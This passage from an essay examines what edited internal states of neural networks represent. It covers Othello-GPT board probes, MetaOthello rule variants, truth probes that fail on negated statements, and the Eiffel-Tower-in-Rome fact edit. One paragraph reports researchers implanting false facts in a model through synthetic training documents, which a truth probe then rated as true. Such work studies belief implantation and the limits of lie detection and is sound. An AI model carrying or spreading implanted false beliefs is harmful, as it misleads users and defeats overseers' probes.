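The origin of a signal doesn't settle its content, though. The brain state we have when we see a dog comes from patterns of light, but few people conclude that it represents light. Landau and Keren stress that content also depends on the parts of a system that use the state. In Othello-GPT, the line detectors combine "d3 is empty" with the colours of d4 and d5, as the rule for legal moves requires. The finding also applies only to whether a square is empty, not to a disc's colour, which can't be read from any single token.

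Edits that erase discs count against one version of the reading about moves. If Black had never played f5 in the example game, White could not have replied f6, and the rest of the game could not have happened. But when Nanda and colleagues erased discs, the network's predictions almost perfectly matched a board missing only the erased disc, so the edit did not work as a change to the whole history of the game. The state could still concern one local fact about that history, whether anyone has played on the square.

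### The same directions under different rules

To separate the board from the moves, researchers need games in which the same moves lead to different boards. *MetaOthello* supplies them. Its researchers trained transformers of Othello-GPT's size on mixtures of two games, with 20 million transcripts of each. One game was always ordinary Othello in the comparisons below, and the other was one of these variants:

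- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a captured line.
- In DelFlank, captured discs leave the board, and a move only has to touch one of the player's own discs.
- In Iago, the rules are those of ordinary Othello, but a scrambled code assigns the tokens to different squares.

Probe vectors from ordinary Othello work almost as well in a variant with different rules as the variant's own vectors do. This is strong evidence that the implanted state isn't about the legal next moves. In DelFlank, a disc of the player's own makes the empty squares around it legal. In ordinary Othello, it can make a move legal at the far end of a line. If one vector has both effects, depending on the game, its content can't be a particular set of legal moves, whereas a disc's colour would explain both effects.

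Researchers could also use DelFlank to test whether the "empty" direction represents "empty" or "nobody has played here", since a square there can be empty after someone has played on it. They could apply the "empty" probe from ordinary Othello to those squares. The direction would track the board if the probe classified them as empty, and the moves if it classified them as occupied.

Some lists of moves are legal in two games but produce different boards. In the mixture with DelFlank, long lists of this kind almost never come from DelFlank, and the network treats them as ordinary Othello. At layer 5, the probe for the ordinary board was about 99 per cent accurate on such lists, and the probe for the DelFlank board only 67 per cent. When the researchers added a vector for "this game is DelFlank" at layer 2, the DelFlank probe's accuracy rose to 77 per cent. The moves were the same, so a state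 that recorded only the moves should not have changed. This modest rise suggests that the network's reading of the board depends on the rules it applies as well as on the moves.

The probe vectors for Iago, the version of Othello with a scrambled vocabulary, at first looked unrelated to those for ordinary Othello, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. When the researchers applied the rotation that best aligned the two sets at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98. The right baseline for that figure is 0.68, which random vectors reached after the same treatment because a rotation in 512 dimensions has a lot of freedom to fit 192 vectors.

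In a separate experiment, the researchers fitted one rotation for the whole network, using matching activations from the two games. They gave the network an ordinary game, rotated its activations at a single layer, and compared its predictions with the corresponding moves in the scrambled code. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing, the network scored −2.9 without the rotation. Rotating the activations raised the score to close to 1 at every layer except the last.

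These results exclude a state tied to particular tokens, such as "token 27 has appeared", but not one tied to the statistics of transcripts. Scrambling the code renames every move but preserves the pattern of which moves follow which, so a network that had learned only that pattern could show the same match. The results don't exclude a state tied to move histories either, since every ordinary game has a scrambled counterpart. The evidence from DelFlank is more informative about content because its rules differ.

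### An edit that leaves the legal moves unchanged

In networks trained on a single game, the implanted state could still plausibly be true or false of the legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that every type of network they tested tended to group boards by their legal moves, as described earlier. The networks may therefore register little more about a board than which moves it allows.

An edit could test this if it changed a disc without changing any legal move until later. The example game provides one after Black's next move, g3, which captures f4. Suppose a researcher now edits g3 from black to white:

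| | Real board | Board with g3 white |
|---|---|---|
| White's legal replies to g3 | c5, c6, d6, d7, e7, f3, g4 | the same seven |
| Black's legal replies after White plays c6 | c3, c4, c5, e3, f7, g4, g5, g6, g7 | the same nine, and h2 |

With g3 white, White gains another line of capture from d6, but d6 was already a legal move. White then plays c6, which captures only d5 on either board, so the boards still differ only at g3. Black can now play h2 on the edited board, capturing the white disc on g3 between h2 and the black disc on f4. On the real board, h2 would capture nothing.

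If the implanted state is about the disc, the edit should leave White's seven replies unchanged and then raise the score for h2 one move later. If it is only about which moves are legal now, the edit has nothing to change, and h2 should stay improbable.

A low score for h2 would be ambiguous, because the network may have recovered the true board from the move list. The researcher would need a comparison, such as the edit to d5 before Black plays g5. That edit changes the legal moves both immediately and one move later. If the false disc on d5 lasted under the same method and the one on g3 did not, the network would seem to carry forward only what affects the current legal moves.

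Even if the score for h2 rose, someone could still say the state is about the legal moves now and in every possible continuation. Almost any difference between two boards eventually affects some legal move, so this content would be accurate for nearly the same boards as content about discs, and hardly any edit could distinguish the two.

The descriptions "d5 is black" and "the moves so far leave d5 black" are even closer. A program generated Othello-GPT's random games without physical discs, so the moves and the rules alone determine the colour of d5. Both descriptions are therefore true in exactly the same games, and an edit that makes one false also makes the other false. A theory of content might prefer one description, but the choice doesn't affect whether the edited state is wrong.

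### Probes that follow something close to truth

In language models the rival contents can diverge, and truth probes sometimes fail when they do. In the failure on negation mentioned earlier, from Levinstein and Herrmann's (2023) *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, probes at LLaMA's last layer classified 82.6 per cent of scientific statements correctly, although they had been trained only on other subjects. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they were right 40.8 per cent of the time.

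About half of the negated statements were true, so a probe for "true and contains no negation", which would call them all false, would get about 50 per cent right. A probe that ignored the word "not" would give each statement and its negation the same label, and should get only about 17 per cent of the negated ones right. The probes' actual score lies between these two figures and is far below what a probe for truth should achieve. Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised it only to 52.6 per cent.

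Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that trains a probe without labels. The probe is trained so that its outputs for a statement and its negation differ and add up to about 1, as probabilities should. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. The probe met the requirement by detecting negation, and its accuracy was 55 per cent.

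A probe's success also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained simple probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. With Llama-2-7B, the probes did not beat chance on any of six topics. With the more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, they beat chance on all six. Beating chance is a low bar, but the result suggests that some models represent truth more consistently than others, and that the earlier failure was partly due to LLaMA itself.

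A probe that passes the negation test could still be tracking something other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list several alternatives, including "true and commonly believed" and "true or asserted in textbooks". Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in a model by training it on synthetic documents, some of them textbooks, and a probe then classified most of those facts as true. If the probe was tracking what texts assert, it classified them correctly, because the training data did assert them.

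### Is the implanted fact about Rome or about text?

A state that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might be about where the tower stands, about what people write, or only about which word comes next. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the second view of ordinary facts. It holds that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" in certain contexts, not that Paris is the capital.

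The negation tests described earlier help show whether the implanted state is only an association with a word, the narrowest of these contents. It is harder to tell whether the state is about the tower or about what people write about it, because people mostly write the truth about famous buildings.

Williams proposes using cases where facts and word patterns diverge. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations so that the relations between countries and cities match the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to match the word patterns instead, and compare how much each change improves the model's performance. For a model trained only to predict text, they should measure how well it predicts text rather than the number of true answers it gives.

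In a 2023 experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues ran part of this test. They pushed the activation for a city's name away from the values that a probe associated with its real latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activation towards those values helped only slightly. But the researchers did not test whether the activation represented word patterns instead, and they scored the answers against real geography although the models had trained only on text.

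Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A language model would still answer "Warsaw". That answer would now be wrong if the model's task is to give true answers, but still right if its task is to predict what people write. Even a perfect experiment of this kind could not settle which task the model has, because its weights and activations would be the same as before the move.

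Williams argues that what the implanted state represents depends on how the model was trained. Next-word prediction changes the weights according to which word came next, whether or not the sentence was true. Later training on human ratings can penalise a false answer because it is false. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome could therefore give a chat model a false state about the tower, while the same edit in a model trained only on text might give it a false state about what people write. Williams allows that the text-only model might also represent real places if that helped it predict text.

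This solution makes content depend on history, which some philosophers find hard to accept. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing an exact copy of a person by chance. If a random process produced a copy of Othello-GPT's weights, flipping d5 in the copy would change its predictions exactly as it does in the original. According to Landau and Keren, Shea would deny that such a copy has settled content until it has begun to learn from feedback. Someone who thinks that a state's present role is enough to give it content would say that the copy already misrepresents d5. The edits would have the same effects in both networks, so only a theory of content can resolve the disagreement.
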